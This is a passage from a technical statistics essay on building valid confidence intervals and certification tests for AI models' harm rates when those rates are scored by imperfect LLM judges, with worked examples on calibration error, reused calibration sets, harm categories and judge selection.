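### Normal approximations with a handful of errors

Every interval in this section adds and subtracts a multiple of a standard error, so it relies on the estimate being approximately normal. Chen and colleagues work on the log-odds scale, which keeps the limits between 0 and 1 but uses the same approximation. The approximation is reasonable for win rates near 50% with dozens of judge errors of each kind. It is less reliable in the running example, where 72% of the variance comes from a false-alarm rate that the evaluators estimated from only two false alarms.

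If the judge's true false positive rate were 0.5%, it would flag none of 401 harmless answers about 13% of the time. The estimates of f and its variance would then both be zero, and the formula would leave out the largest source of uncertainty. With the other counts unchanged, the Rogan-Gladen interval would run from 1.3% to 2.3%, which is about half as wide as before and excludes the original estimate of 1.2%. The added counts keep the estimated variance above zero by including an imaginary false alarm, which is an arbitrary choice.

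PPI is unbiased at any sample size, but its interval isn't exact. With 523 random labels, the judge and the humans would disagree on about 3.6 answers on average (2.6 false alarms and one miss). Both the correction and its estimated variance depend on those few answers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* replaces the Wald formula with a PPI version of the Wilson interval for yes-or-no scores, and reports coverage near or above the nominal level on simulated and real judge data. That is encouraging for small samples, but rare harms are harder, and Chen and colleagues' simulations didn't go below a true rate of 10%. A separate calculation, with s and f as unknowns, is needed to find how often the corrected intervals contain the true rate at counts like those in the running example.

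## Inverting tests when the judge's error rates are unknown

With a perfect judge, each candidate rate θ0 determined the probability of every possible count, so a computer could find an exact cutoff for its test. With a fallible judge this no longer works, because the probabilities also depend on the sensitivity s and the false positive rate f, which θ0 does not determine. Suppose that 1% of answers are harmful and s is 84%. On average, the judge flags about 31 of 3,300 test answers if f is 0.1%, 44 if f is 0.5%, and 60 if f is 1%. The observed count of 50 would be very surprising if f were 0.1% but unremarkable if it were 0.5% or 1%, so the count provides little evidence about whether the harm rate is 1% until we know something about f.

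A hypothesis is simple if it fixes the distribution of the data completely, and composite if it doesn't. "The harm rate is 1%" is composite here because it leaves s and f unspecified. Neyman's inversion still applies, but each test must keep its 5% error rate at every combination of s and f that the judge could have.

### Could every flag be a false alarm?

The candidate θ0 = 0 is the easiest to work through by hand, and testing it shows whether the running example gives evidence of any harm. If no test answer is harmful, every flag is a false alarm, so the flagged rate p equals f whatever the sensitivity. The test therefore compares the judge's flagged rate on the test set, 1.52%, with its flagged rate on the harmless calibration answers, 0.50%, a difference of 1.02 percentage points.

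Whether a difference of 1.02 points is enough to reject zero depends on how we estimate the variance. If we estimate it from the two observed rates, the standard error is 0.41 points and the difference is z = 2.47 standard errors. That exceeds 1.96, so the test rejects zero, in line with the plain Wald interval of 0.3% to 2.2%. But if the hypothesis is true, both samples estimate the same probability, so it is natural to pool them, which gives 52 flags in 3,701 answers, or 1.41%. The standard error is then 0.62 points, z is 1.63, and zero stays in the interval.

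The two calculations disagree because there were only two false alarms. If f were 1.41%, 401 harmless answers would produce between five and six on average. A count that is low by chance makes the estimate of f too small and makes it look more precise than it is. The Wald test for a single rate had the same weakness.

DiCiccio and colleagues note that this candidate also has an exact test, which treats the total of 52 flags as fixed. If all 52 are false alarms, each of the 3,701 answers was equally likely to be among them, whatever f is. The chance that two or fewer of the flags fall among the 401 calibration answers is then 6.8%, so a test that allows 2.5% in each tail doesn't reject zero. This method works only at zero, because at any other θ0 the unknown s and f no longer cancel.

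### Plug-in values and worst cases

For the other candidates, the simplest remedy is to plug in estimates of s and f. For each θ0, the evaluator finds the s and f that make the observed counts most probable if the harm rate is θ0, then tests θ0 as if these constrained estimates were the true values. The test can use either a normal approximation with the constrained variance or simulated counts.

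The constraint changes both ends of the interval, which now runs from 0 to just under 2%. If 2% of the test answers were harmful, the judge would flag about 56 harmful answers on average, more than the 50 flags observed. The constrained fit therefore attributes few flags to false alarms. Its estimate of f falls to about 0.2%, which lowers the variance. The gap between the flagged rate and its predicted value is then 2.02 standard errors, compared with 1.61 when the variance comes from the unconstrained estimates. So the constrained test rejects 2%, which the plain Wald interval includes.

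Plugging in gives no guarantee, because the constrained estimates may be wrong. The cautious alternative is to take the worst case. Let T be a test statistic for which large values count against θ0, and let t be its observed value. (The letter p already means the flagged rate, so q stands for the p-value here.) The worst-case p-value is

q(θ0) = max over all s and f of P(T ≥ t; θ0, s, f).

The maximum p-value over s and f is never smaller than the p-value at their true values, so a test based on it can't reject a true θ0 too often. But the maximum may occur at implausible values of s and f. If the statistic is the plain difference in flagged rates, the p-value for θ0 = 0 is largest when the judge flags half of all harmless answers, because sampling noise is largest there. A difference of 1.02 percentage points or more would then occur 35% of the time. A judge that flagged only 2 of 401 harmless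 answers clearly doesn't have a false positive rate of 50%.

Roger Berger and Dennis Boos proposed a compromise in 1994. First build a confidence region R that contains the true nuisance parameters with probability at least 1 − γ, where γ is small, such as 0.1%. Then search for the worst case only inside R, and add γ to the result:

q(θ0) = max over (s, f) in R of P(T ≥ t; θ0, s, f) + γ.

Adding γ accounts for the chance that R excludes the true s and f. Suppose θ0 is true and the test rejects when q is at most u, for some u of at least γ. A false rejection can happen in two ways. R may exclude the true s and f, which has probability at most γ. Otherwise, R contains them and the p-value at the true s and f is at most u − γ, which has probability at most u − γ. The probability of a false rejection is therefore at most u. The argument doesn't require a large sample or a normal approximation.

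These are the one-sided p-values for θ0 = 0 in the running example, with the difference in flagged rates as the statistic:

| Treatment of f | Value of f used | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained estimate | 1.4% | 4% |
| Worst case in a 99.9% region, plus γ | 2.4% | 10% |
| Worst case over all values | 50% | 35% |

All three exceed 2.5%, so zero stays in the interval whichever treatment the evaluator chooses. The choice matters more for candidate values nearer the estimate, and it determines where the interval's upper end falls.

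DiCiccio and colleagues build the region for s and the flagged rate p instead of s and f. For a given θ0, s and p determine f. The large test set gives a precise estimate of p, so at θ0 = 0 the region stops at f = 2.4%. A region for f based only on the 401 harmless answers would have stopped at about 3.2%.

A computer can't check infinitely many values, and a grid could miss the worst one. DiCiccio and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the region into small rectangles. Their statistic always moves in the same direction when one of the three counts rises, so one calculation at a rectangle's most extreme values bounds the p-value everywhere inside it. In one setting, leaving out this correction made the intervals only 3.5% shorter, so the correction seems worth including.

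### Coverage at the running example's counts

DiCiccio and colleagues simulated all of these methods with p, s and f set to their estimates, which makes the true rate 1.2%. Their simulations also include the percentile bootstrap and projection. The percentile bootstrap draws new counts using the observed rates, recomputes the corrected harm rate each time, and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results. For projection, the joint confidence set combines separate exact intervals for p, s and f, with levels chosen so that all three contain their true values at once 95% of the time.

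| Method (nominal level 95%) | Average length, percentage points | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Delta method (plain Wald) | 1.85 | 90.4% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 1.86 | 89.5% |
| Likelihood ratio, standard cutoff | 1.77 | 92.7% |
| Signed root of the likelihood ratio, simulated cutoff | 1.86 | 95.1% |
| Wald-type inversion, constrained variance | 1.91–1.93 | 96.3% |
| Worst case over a region, γ = 1% | 2.59 | 99.8% |
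| Worst case over a region, γ = 0.01% | 2.83 | 99.9% |
| Projection | 2.70 | 100.0% |

Most of the delta method's misses come from the 13% of repetitions in which the judge flags none of the 401 harmless calibration answers. Nearly two thirds of the resulting intervals lie wholly above the true rate, making the model look more harmful than it is. These intervals account for roughly 8.5 of the 9.6 percentage points of missed coverage. The bootstrap can't fix this, because new samples drawn with a false positive rate of zero never contain a false positive.

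The constrained Wald-type inversion fixes most of the problem and makes the intervals 3% to 4% longer. Inverting the signed root of the likelihood ratio does slightly better. The likelihood ratio compares the probability of the counts under the best-fitting parameter values when the harm rate is fixed at θ0 with their probability under the best-fitting values when nothing is constrained. Its square root is given a sign that shows whether the estimate is above or below θ0, which allows a separate test in each direction. In the running example, the signed root for θ0 = 0 is 1.85, so this method also keeps zero in the interval.

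DiCiccio and colleagues also varied the inputs one at a time. The delta method's coverage was below 90% in most settings and fell sharply when the harmless calibration set was small or flags were rare. The inverted tests' coverage stayed close to 95% in most settings.

The methods that guarantee coverage give longer intervals. Intervals from the worst case over a region were 40% to 53% longer than the delta method's, and they almost always covered the true rate. For the observed counts, they run from 0 to between 2.6% and 2.8%, depending on γ. The larger γ gave the shorter interval here, although a γ of 1% uses up two fifths of the 2.5% allowed in each tail. Projection intervals were 46% longer than the delta method's, and the upper end for the observed counts is also 2.8%. DiCiccio and colleagues print a lower end of 0.1% for projection, but by their own definition it should be zero, since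 the separate intervals allow p and f to both be 1.5%.

### A less wasteful worst case

Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020), in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence*, developed a similar method for the same antibody survey, which some of them had helped to run. They start with a 99.9% interval for each of p, s and f. For each candidate harm rate, they take a dense grid of combinations consistent with the candidate and the three intervals, simulate counts for each combination, and record the largest p-value. They keep the candidate if that p-value is at least 0.047. This threshold is 0.05 minus 0.001 for each starting interval's chance of missing the true value, which is the Berger-Boos correction in another form.

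Their statistic is the corrected estimate minus the candidate value, divided by its standard error. DiCiccio and colleagues use the linear statistic without this division, and its spread depends heavily on the nuisance parameters. Its 97.5th percentile is about four times as large at a flagged rate of 5% as at the constrained estimate. When the spread varies that much, the worst case is far from the typical case, so the interval has to be long. Dividing by the standard error removes much of this variation.

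The simulations suggest that the division helps a lot. Cai and colleagues set the true rate to 1.2% and used 371 harmless calibration answers. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, coverage was 88.6% for a delta interval, 89.8% for the bootstrap and 98.2% for the exact method. The exact intervals were roughly a fifth longer than the bootstrap's, a much smaller penalty than DiCiccio and colleagues found. The two simulations used different counts, so the comparison is rough.

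The guarantee of Cai and colleagues doesn't account for gaps in the net or noise in the simulated p-values. In one setting, with 3,324 harmless calibration answers and a judge whose false-positive rate is zero, the "exact" interval had 93.2% coverage in 1,000 simulated datasets. The shortfall could be due to chance or to the net. DiCiccio and colleagues would also like to use a divided statistic, but their correction for the grid requires a statistic that is monotone in each count, and a divided statistic may not be.

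Cai and colleagues also tested shortcuts. Fixing s at its estimate and searching only over p and f kept coverage at 94.9% or above with 371 harmless answers, since errors in s matter little when harm is rare. Fixing p as well made coverage much too low when false alarms were very rare. It fell to 46% for a judge that never raises any. The full method takes about half a minute on a desktop computer, so there is little reason to risk a shortcut.

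Labeling more harmless examples improves the answer more than any of these refinements. An early version of the survey's data had 3 false positives in 371 negative samples, and the exact interval was 0 to 2.06%. After the survey team pooled further samples, the data had 16 false positives in 3,324, and the interval became 0.68% to 1.87%. Pooling assumes that the false positive rate was the same in every source, and critics of the survey doubted that.

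### Certifying that a rate is below a threshold

A safety team may need only one test from the family, to check whether the harm rate is below a limit θ0. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the linear statistic to language-model judges for this purpose. It converts the limit into a flagged rate, f + Jθ0, using estimates of s and f from a random human-labelled sample. The model passes if the judge's flagged rate on a large test set is below that value by at least 1.645 standard errors, which should allow an unsafe model to pass at most 5% of the time. In the running example, the model would pass with a limit of 2.1% and fail with a limit of 2.0%.

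Feng and colleagues describe this error control as holding in finite samples. However, their cutoff uses a normal quantile and estimated variances, which can fail badly with few labels. Suppose the limit and the true rate are both 25%, s is 90% and f is 1%. The judge then has a 27% chance of agreeing with all 40 human labels. When it does, the test treats the judge as perfect, so the expected flag rate at the limit is 25%. The judge flags only about 23.25% of the test answers, because it misses some harms. With 10,000 test answers that shortfall looks highly significant, and the model passes in 99% of these cases. An unsafe model therefore passes in at least 26% of all repetitions.

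With 100 labels, the number in their main illustration, the judge would agree with every label only about 4% of the time. But rare harms cause another problem. At a harm rate of 1%, a random sample of 100 answers contains no harmful ones 37% of the time, which leaves no estimate of s. Taking the worst case over a region handles both situations, because an exact interval for s is wide when there are few harmful answers and runs from 0 to 1 when there are none.

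### A WALDO-style procedure for judge counts

WALDO estimates its critical values from simulations, and a judge-scored evaluation is easy to simulate because it consists of three binomial draws. The following procedure treats s and f as unknown parameters.

1. Draw many combinations of θ, s and f. For each, simulate the number of flags in the test set and in the two calibration groups, using the real sample sizes.
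2. Choose a statistic τ. It can be WALDO's, with a predictor trained to estimate θ from the three counts, or the square of the linear statistic divided by its estimated variance.
3. On a fresh set of simulations, compute τ at the true θ and fit a quantile regression on all three parameters. With γ = 0.1%, the target is the 95.1st percentile, which gives a critical value C(θ, s, f).
4. For the real counts, build a 99.9% region R for s and f. Keep each θ0 for which τ is no larger than the highest C(θ0, s, f) in R.
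5. On a third set of simulations, estimate coverage as a function of θ, s and f together.

Nobody appears to have published this combination for judge counts, although a short search can't rule it out. The parts all come from published work, the statistic from Masserano and colleagues and the learned cutoffs and coverage check from Dalmasso and colleagues. The closest method is in *Classification under Nuisance Parameters and Generalized Label Shift in Likelihood-Free Inference*, which also learns how a test behaves across the nuisance parameters, takes the worst case over a 1 − γ region and tests at level α − γ. However, it tests the class of a single item rather than a rate.

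The worst case in step 4 takes the most computation, but there is some evidence that it is needed. Dalmasso and colleagues tried methods that take less computation on a particle-physics problem with nearly the same structure as judge scoring. Physicists count events in a region that contains background and possibly a signal, and count again in a control region that contains only background. The background corresponds to the judge's false alarms, and the detector's efficiency corresponds to the judge's sensitivity. At one central parameter setting, all five methods appeared to have correct coverage in 100 repetitions, but a map of coverage over the whole parameter space showed failures elsewhere. A method that averaged over the nuisance parameters had too little coverage in 4% of the space, and far too little in part of that region. A method that plugged in their best-fitting values had slightly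 too little coverage over a larger region.

The shortage of simulations at low harm rates is worse with three parameters than with one. If the draws in step 3 are spread evenly over all values of θ, s and f, only 1 in 2,500 has both a harm rate and a false positive rate below 2%, so the evaluator should concentrate the draws in that region.

For a single evaluation with three counts, the learned version has no clear advantage over direct simulation, which takes half a minute. It could save time for a laboratory that tests many models with the same sample sizes, since new counts need no new simulations. It might also help with weighted rates. An evaluation that weights its results across 16 policy areas has 18 unknown probabilities, one for each area plus s and f. DiCiccio and colleagues' method would need a 17-dimensional grid, which would have 10¹⁷ combinations with ten points in each dimension.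 A search over a fitted function doesn't need a grid, but nobody has shown that the fit would be accurate enough.

### Judges that are barely better than chance

The corrected estimate divides by J, so it is unreliable when the judge is weak. In one case study in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Mistral Large judged Gemma 3 12B's answers to biology questions. The estimated J was 0.094, with a 95% interval from −0.056 to 0.247. The interval includes zero, so the judge may have been no better than chance. When the same judge scored the same model's answers to mathematics questions, J was about 0.4.

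The linear statistic avoids the division. If the true rate is θ0, then

p − (1 − θ0)f − θ0s = 0

whatever the value of J, so an evaluator can put in the three observed rates and test whether the result is too far from zero. Multiplying out the denominator in this way is an old idea, known as Fieller's method after the statistician Edgar Fieller. For good judges the answer hardly differs from the delta method's. For weak judges the two can contradict each other.

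Suppose a model is completely harmless, and the judge has s = 50% and f = 45%. The evaluators have 5,000 known harmful answers and 5,000 test answers, but only 50 known harmless ones. By bad luck the judge flags 18 of those 50, or 36%. It flags half of the known harmful answers and 45% of the test answers, as expected. The corrected harm rate is (45 − 36)/(50 − 36), or 64%. The delta interval runs from 28% to 100%, and the interval from the linear statistic runs from 0 to 84%.

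The second answer is the sensible one. A harm rate of 100% cannot be reconciled with the data, because the judge would then have flagged about 50% of the test answers, and both rates come from large samples. A harm rate of zero is quite possible, because the 36% comes from only 50 answers. The delta method gets both ends wrong because a low estimate of f pushes the estimated harm rate towards 100%, where errors in f have little weight in the variance formula. With these sample sizes, the delta interval lies entirely above the true rate of zero in about one repetition in five.

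The delta method can also produce intervals that cover too often. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, Rogan-Gladen intervals tended to do this when human labels were few and the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both between 60% and 80%. Coverage with a weak judge can therefore be too high or too low, so an evaluator can't correct the intervals by multiplying their width by a fixed factor.

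Sometimes the test based on the linear statistic rejects no harm rate. If the judge flags 40 of 100 harmless answers, 50 of 100 harmful ones and 450 of 1,000 test answers, then every harm rate from 0 to 100% is within one standard error of the data, so the confidence set is the whole range. No valid method can entirely avoid such sets.

If J is exactly zero, the counts have the same distribution whatever the harm rate is. A valid 95% set must contain θ0 at least 95% of the time when θ0 is the true rate, and therefore also when any other rate is true. Since this holds for every θ0, the relation between length and power that Ghosh and Pratt found implies that the expected length of the set is at least 95 of the 100 percentage points. The probabilities of the counts change smoothly with s and f, so the bound is almost the same when J is slightly above zero.

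Leon Gleser and Jiunn Hwang proved the general result for ratios in 1987. As *Is the Linear Threshold Good Enough?* (2026) summarises it, no confidence set for a ratio can have both correct coverage and finite expected length if the denominator's limiting distribution includes zero. In 1997 Jean-Marie Dufour extended the idea to a wide class of econometric models, showing that a valid set for a parameter that the data may fail to identify must sometimes be unbounded. An interval of the form "estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors" is always finite, so it can't be valid everywhere in such a model. A harm rate can't exceed 100%, so a valid set for a rate scored by a judge must sometimes cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%.

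A large enough sample solves the problem for any fixed J above zero, but no single sample size is enough for every J. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) simulates this in a related problem, inference with missing data, where the auxiliary variable that makes the estimate possible becomes less informative as the sample grows. The nominal 95% Wald interval had coverage of 92.1%, 89.0% and 90.9% with 500, 2,000 and 8,000 observations. The Anderson-Rubin set, which avoids dividing by the weak quantity, kept its nominal coverage throughout and was sometimes unbounded.

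These results apply to calibration sets that provide information only about s and f. A random sample of human-labelled answers measures θ directly, so an exact interval from the human labels alone is valid and reasonably short even if J is zero. PPI++ also uses such labels. In the two-model comparisons simulated in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, its intervals stayed near nominal coverage at every J.

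Random labels can be the better choice even with a good judge. If the 523 labels in the running example had gone to randomly chosen test answers, about six of those answers would have been harmful, assuming a rate of 1.2%. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 6 in 523 runs from 0.4% to 2.5% and has guaranteed coverage without using the judge's 3,300 labels. It excludes zero and is shorter than the guaranteed interval that does use them, which runs from 0 to 2.6%.

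## Coverage given one calibration set, one harm category or one chosen judge

An interval method can have 95% coverage at every θ, s and f and still have lower coverage for a particular laboratory, because the 95% is an average over calibration sets. Each simulated repetition draws new human-labelled answers as well as new test answers, as did each of Chen and colleagues' random splits of real votes. But a laboratory usually pays for one calibration set and uses it for every model it tests, so the coverage that matters to it is over repetitions that keep that set and change only the test answers.

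### One calibration set, many test sets

Suppose the true harm rate is 1.2%, s is 84.4% and f is 0.5%. As before, 13% of calibration sets contain no false alarms, which makes the estimates of f and its variance both zero. Suppose an evaluator draws such a set, estimates s correctly and has the judge label an almost unlimited number of test answers. The flagged rate settles at 1.51%, and the plain Wald interval runs from 1.65% to 1.92%. With the same calibration set, the interval will also miss the true rate on nearly every new test set.

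| False alarms in 401 | Probability | Plain interval, unlimited test answers | Contains 1.2%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 1.65% to 1.92% | no |
| 1 | 27% | 0.91% to 2.08% | yes |
| 2 | 27% | 0.38% to 2.02% | yes |
| 3 | 18% | 0 to 1.91% | yes |
| 4 to 7 | 14% | 0 to between 1.27% and 1.77% | yes |

Average coverage is therefore about 86%, but no single calibration set gives 86% coverage. Depending on the calibration set, the interval contains the true rate for practically every test set or for practically none. With 3,300 test answers the split is less sharp, and about a third of the intervals from a calibration set without false alarms still contain the true rate. These successes come from chance variation in the test set and disappear as more test answers are collected.

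A more accurate judge can lower average coverage. If the false-alarm rate f were 0.2%, 45% of calibration sets would contain no false alarms, and average coverage with unlimited test answers would fall to about 55%.

With the added counts that Lee and colleagues use, a calibration set with no false alarms would give an interval from about 0.9% to 2.1%, which contains the true rate. But if f were 0.75%, a calibration set would have no false alarms 5% of the time, and their interval would then also miss the true rate on nearly every test set.

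Every model scored with the same calibration set is affected by the same calibration error. When the estimate of f is zero, the corrected rate converges to θ + f(1 − θ)/s, which is about 0.6 percentage points too high for any model with a low harm rate. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would appear to have a rate of 0.7%. If a laboratory tests ten models with rates near 1.2%, about 1.3 of the ten intervals would miss the true rate on average, whether the models share a calibration set or each have their own. With a shared set, however, there is a 13% chance that all ten miss together.

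The error in f affects differences between the models much less, because it cancels if the judge errs in the same way on both. PPI needs new human labels for each model, so only estimates for the same model share an error. Rerunning the judge on more answers from that model does not reduce the error from those labels.

### A region for the judge's error rates

This problem is older than language models. Scheffe (1973), in *A Statistical Theory of Calibration*, considered a single calibration experiment followed by a very large number of measurements. Krishnamoorthy, Kulkarni and Mathew, in *Multiple Use One-sided Hypotheses Testing in Univariate Linear Calibration*, give the example of breath tests for alcohol. A laboratory fits a line relating breath readings to blood tests once, and the police then use that line to test any number of drivers against a legal limit.

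The guarantee has two levels. The calibration data must, with a probability of, say, 95%, be good enough to keep the long-run share of wrongly rejected hypotheses at or below 5%. The 95% refers to the one calibration experiment and the 5% to the tests that follow. Averaging over both would hide the case where a bad calibration affects every driver's test.

The same idea works for a judge, in three steps.

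1. Use the calibration counts to build a region R that contains the true s and f with probability at least 1 − γ. A Clopper-Pearson interval for each, at level 1 − γ/2, is enough.
2. For every pair (s, f) in R, build the interval for θ that would be valid if that pair were true. This means taking a Clopper-Pearson interval for the flagged rate p at level 1 − α and converting both ends with θ = (p − f)/(s − f).
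3. Report an interval C wide enough to contain all of these intervals.

To prove that this works, hold the calibration set fixed and suppose that R contains the true pair (s\*, f\*). C contains the interval built for that pair, so for any later test set

P(θ ∈ C | calibration set) ≥ P(θ ∈ C(s\*, f\*)) ≥ 1 − α.

The first inequality holds because a larger set is at least as likely to contain θ. The second holds because the test answers are independent of the calibration set, so fixing that set doesn't change their distribution. The argument holds however many models the laboratory tests. When α is 5%, each later interval has at least 95% coverage if R contains the truth. R misses the truth with probability at most γ, and in that case the argument gives no coverage guarantee.

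The corrected rate falls when either s or f rises, so the evaluator can compute the lower end of C from their highest values in R and the upper end from their lowest, without searching the whole region. In the example with no false alarms, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for f runs from 0 to 0.92%. Even with s known and unlimited test answers, the interval for the harm rate runs from 0.7% to 1.8%, which contains 1.2%.

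For the actual counts in the running example, with γ and α both 5%, the interval runs from 0 to about 2.6%. The stronger guarantee makes it wider than the plain interval, which was 0.3% to 2.2%.

The projection interval that DiCiccio and colleagues tested already has a guarantee of this kind. Its separate intervals for s and f both contain the true values with probability at least 96.6%, and whenever they do, coverage on each later test set is at least 98.3%. Its near-100% average coverage looked excessive for a calibration set used once, but it seems much more reasonable for one that a laboratory reuses for a year. The Berger-Boos p-value uses a similar region but controls the error only on average over calibration sets.

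### Certification with 100 human labels

Feng and colleagues appear to offer a conditional guarantee in *Noisy but Valid*. Written out in full, their test passes a model if the judge flags a smaller share of the test answers than

p₀ − 1.645 √[p₀(1 − p₀)/n + θ0² s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ0)² f(1 − f)/m₀],

where p₀ = f + Jθ0 is the flagged rate at the limit θ0, and s and f are the calibration estimates. The last two terms make the test stricter when there are few human labels.

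Their main simulation used a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, with true failure rates from 1% to 50%. They ran 1,000 trials, redrawing both datasets each time. They repeated the procedure with toxic comments, hateful tweets and answers from Alpaca-7B. They report that the test kept the rate of wrongly certified models at or below the nominal 5%.

The results on power were more mixed. The test certified safe models more often than the human labels alone did, but only when the judge was good. With s at 95%, it had a clear advantage when f was 5% and none when f was 50%. PPI methods usually did better than the new test. No practical method did better than a version of the test that used the exact values of s and f.

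Theorem 5.1, the basis of their finite-sample claim, bounds the error by 5% plus a remainder of order

1/√n + 1/√m₁ + 1/√m₀,

which vanishes only as all three samples grow. The theorem gives no constant for the remainder. With 100 random labels and a failure rate of 25%, there would be about 25 positive and 75 negative calibration answers, and the sum is 0.33. If the constant were 1, the theorem would allow an unsafe model to pass 38% of the time. The evidence that 100 labels are enough therefore comes from the simulations, and it applies to failure rates like the ones they tried. The paper itself warns that its normal approximation may be inaccurate for very small calibration sets and rare failures, and it suggests Clopper-Pearson bounds for those cases.

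Feng and colleagues also state the theorem "conditioned on" the human-labelled set, but their proof does not give the coverage guarantee that a reused calibration set needs. The proof in Appendix D.2 starts by fixing the set, but then treats the estimates of s and f as binomial random variables, with m₁ and m₀ trials, and averages over their possible values. Only the numbers of positive and negative answers stay fixed.

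The wording is correct if it means that the human labels are fixed while the judge's verdicts on the same answers vary from run to run. But the binomial formula then requires the judge to have the same chance of flagging every harmful answer, and if the judge always repeats its verdicts, there is nothing to average over. So I think it is fairer to say that the error approaches 5% in large samples, on average over the judge's calibration verdicts. Another appendix describes the guarantee as holding "in expectation over the randomness" of both datasets.

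At these sample sizes, a model's chance of passing with a particular calibration set can be far from the average over calibration sets. If s is 90%, f is 10% and the true rate is exactly at the 25% limit, the calibration set accounts for about 98% of the variance in the comparison. By a normal approximation, such a model would pass more often than not with about 5% of calibration sets, and at least 95% of the time with about 3%.

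The paper's appendix gives an example of one of these unlucky sets. The model under test was a hate-speech classifier that was wrong on 41% of tweets, and the limit was 30%. Among 25 human-labelled tweets, the judge flagged all 8 of the classifier's errors, but also 9 of the 17 correct classifications. The estimate of f was therefore 53%, which put the cutoff at about 46%. The judge flagged 44.7% of the test set, so the classifier passed.

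That estimate of f was far too high. With 41% of classifications wrong and about 44% flagged, a false positive rate of 53% would mean that the judge caught only 31% of the errors. In three more examples in the appendix, with the same classifier and judge, the judge flagged between 43.5% and 43.8% of classifications. All of these rates are below 46%, so an evaluator who kept this calibration set would probably certify the classifier every time.

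Using a confidence region for s and f would have prevented this. The test then passes a model only if an upper confidence bound on its flagged rate is below the smallest value of f + Jθ0 in the region. With a 95% confidence region, the cutoff for the tweets falls to about 38%, and the classifier fails. This change also makes good models harder to certify. In the running example, when limits are tested in steps of 0.1 percentage points, the lowest limit the model could meet rises from 2.1% to 2.5%.

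### Harm categories

An overall harm rate is a weighted average, θ = Σ wₖθₖ, where wₖ is the share of test answers in category k and θₖ is the harm rate in that category. A valid interval for θ does not determine the rates in individual categories. With 14 categories of equal size, an overall rate of 1.2% could come from 1.2% in each, or from no harm in 13 and about 17% in the last.

Evaluators can compute an interval for each category, but the chance that at least one interval misses its true rate grows with the number of categories. If 14 intervals are independent and each has 95% coverage, all of them contain their true rates with probability 0.95¹⁴, or 49%. The probability would be 44% for the 16 policy areas in Anthropic's test and 38% for the 19 harm categories in the judge prompt that Feng and colleagues used with Alpaca-7B.

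The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error among the intervals. With 14 categories, each interval has a level of 99.6%, and all 14 contain their true rates at least 95% of the time, whether or not the intervals are independent. If 3,300 test answers were spread evenly, each category would have about 236. For a category with no flags, the correction would raise the upper limit on the flagged rate from 1.6% to 2.6%.

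An evaluator can claim that every category is below 2% without the correction. If that claim is false, at least one category is at or above 2%, and the model can pass only if the test for that category wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5% of the time. The correction is needed for a claim that nine particular categories are below 2% if the evaluator picked them because they passed. It is also needed for a claim about the worst category, because if all 14 had the same true rate, the chance that at least one interval lay entirely above that rate could be as high as 30%.

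These calculations assume independent intervals, but categories that share a calibration set also share its errors. If the estimate of f is too low, all 14 corrected rates will tend to be too high. Using the same region R for every category accounts for these shared errors, and only the intervals for the flagged rates then need the Bonferroni correction.

All of this assumes that s and f are the same in every category, which is doubtful. Suppose two categories are equally large and both have a harm rate of 1%, but the judge's false positive rate is 0.1% in one and 0.9% in the other. Correcting both with the pooled rate of 0.5% gives harm rates of about 0.5% and 1.5%. The average of the two estimates is exactly right, so the overall interval can be valid even though each category's estimate is off by about half the true rate. More data would narrow the category intervals around these wrong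 values.

Real judges show such differences. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compared a grader with human labels on 5,000 decisions, each about one answer and one category. The grader made 233 false positives, 118 of them about violence, and 76 false negatives, 34 of them about sexual content. Many of the false positives came from safe text that used words associated with harm. On a set of rewritten queries in *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, the judge PolyGuard disagreed with the reference labels on 59% of answers in its best category and 80% in its worst.

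Evaluators can't easily tell in advance which harm categories a judge will grade poorly. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found judges more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. For the grader above, though, violence was the largest source of false positives. The studies used different judges and measured different things, so their findings don't contradict each other, but neither provides error rates that an evaluator can reuse.

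The direct solution is to estimate s and f separately in each category. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) does this for its automated evaluator with 600 human-labelled responses and reports a Wilson interval for each harm domain and each model. It describes the breakdown as preliminary. Caution is sensible because 600 labels spread evenly over 14 categories would leave about 43 in each. Even if all 43 answers were harmless and the judge flagged none, f could be as high as 8%. For harm rates near 1%, a random sample of human labels from the category may then be more useful than the judge.

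The grouped version of maximum likelihood from Shen and colleagues doesn't solve this problem, because it groups by the judge's confidence rather than by type of harm.

### Choosing the judge

Evaluators often try several judges or prompts and keep the one that agrees best with the human labels. Feng and colleagues, for example, compared two single prompts with a vote between two judges on the toxic comments, and the vote did best. If evaluators then estimate s and f from the same labels, the estimates will be too favourable, because the chosen judge's agreement with those labels is partly due to chance.

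Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts that all have a true false positive rate of 0.5%, and picks the one with the fewest false alarms among the 401 harmless answers. A single prompt has a 13% chance of no false alarms. If the prompts' errors were independent, the chance that at least one of the ten had none would be 1 − 0.866¹⁰, or 76%. The plain interval with unlimited test answers would then miss about three times in four. Prompts for the same model tend to produce the same errors, so the real figure would be lower, but selection can only increase the chance of seeing no false alarms.

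Feng and colleagues advise choosing the judge on separate data or, if that is impossible, applying a correction such as Bonferroni. For ten prompts, this correction builds each region with a tenth of the allowed error. All ten regions then contain their true values with probability at least 95%, so the chosen prompt's region does too. With no false alarms in 401, the upper limit for f rises from 0.92% to 1.48%. In the earlier example with s known, the interval would widen from 0.7%–1.8% to almost 0–1.8%.

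Splitting the existing labels would loosen the limit on f slightly more here. If the evaluator chose the prompt on 200 of the harmless answers and calibrated on the other 201, the upper limit for f would be 1.8% even if the judge made no errors on those 201, and the interval would start at 0. The advantage of separate data is that the evaluator doesn't have to count the prompts tried. Bonferroni requires a fixed list of prompts, which an evaluator doesn't have when rewriting the prompt to fix the judge's mistakes.

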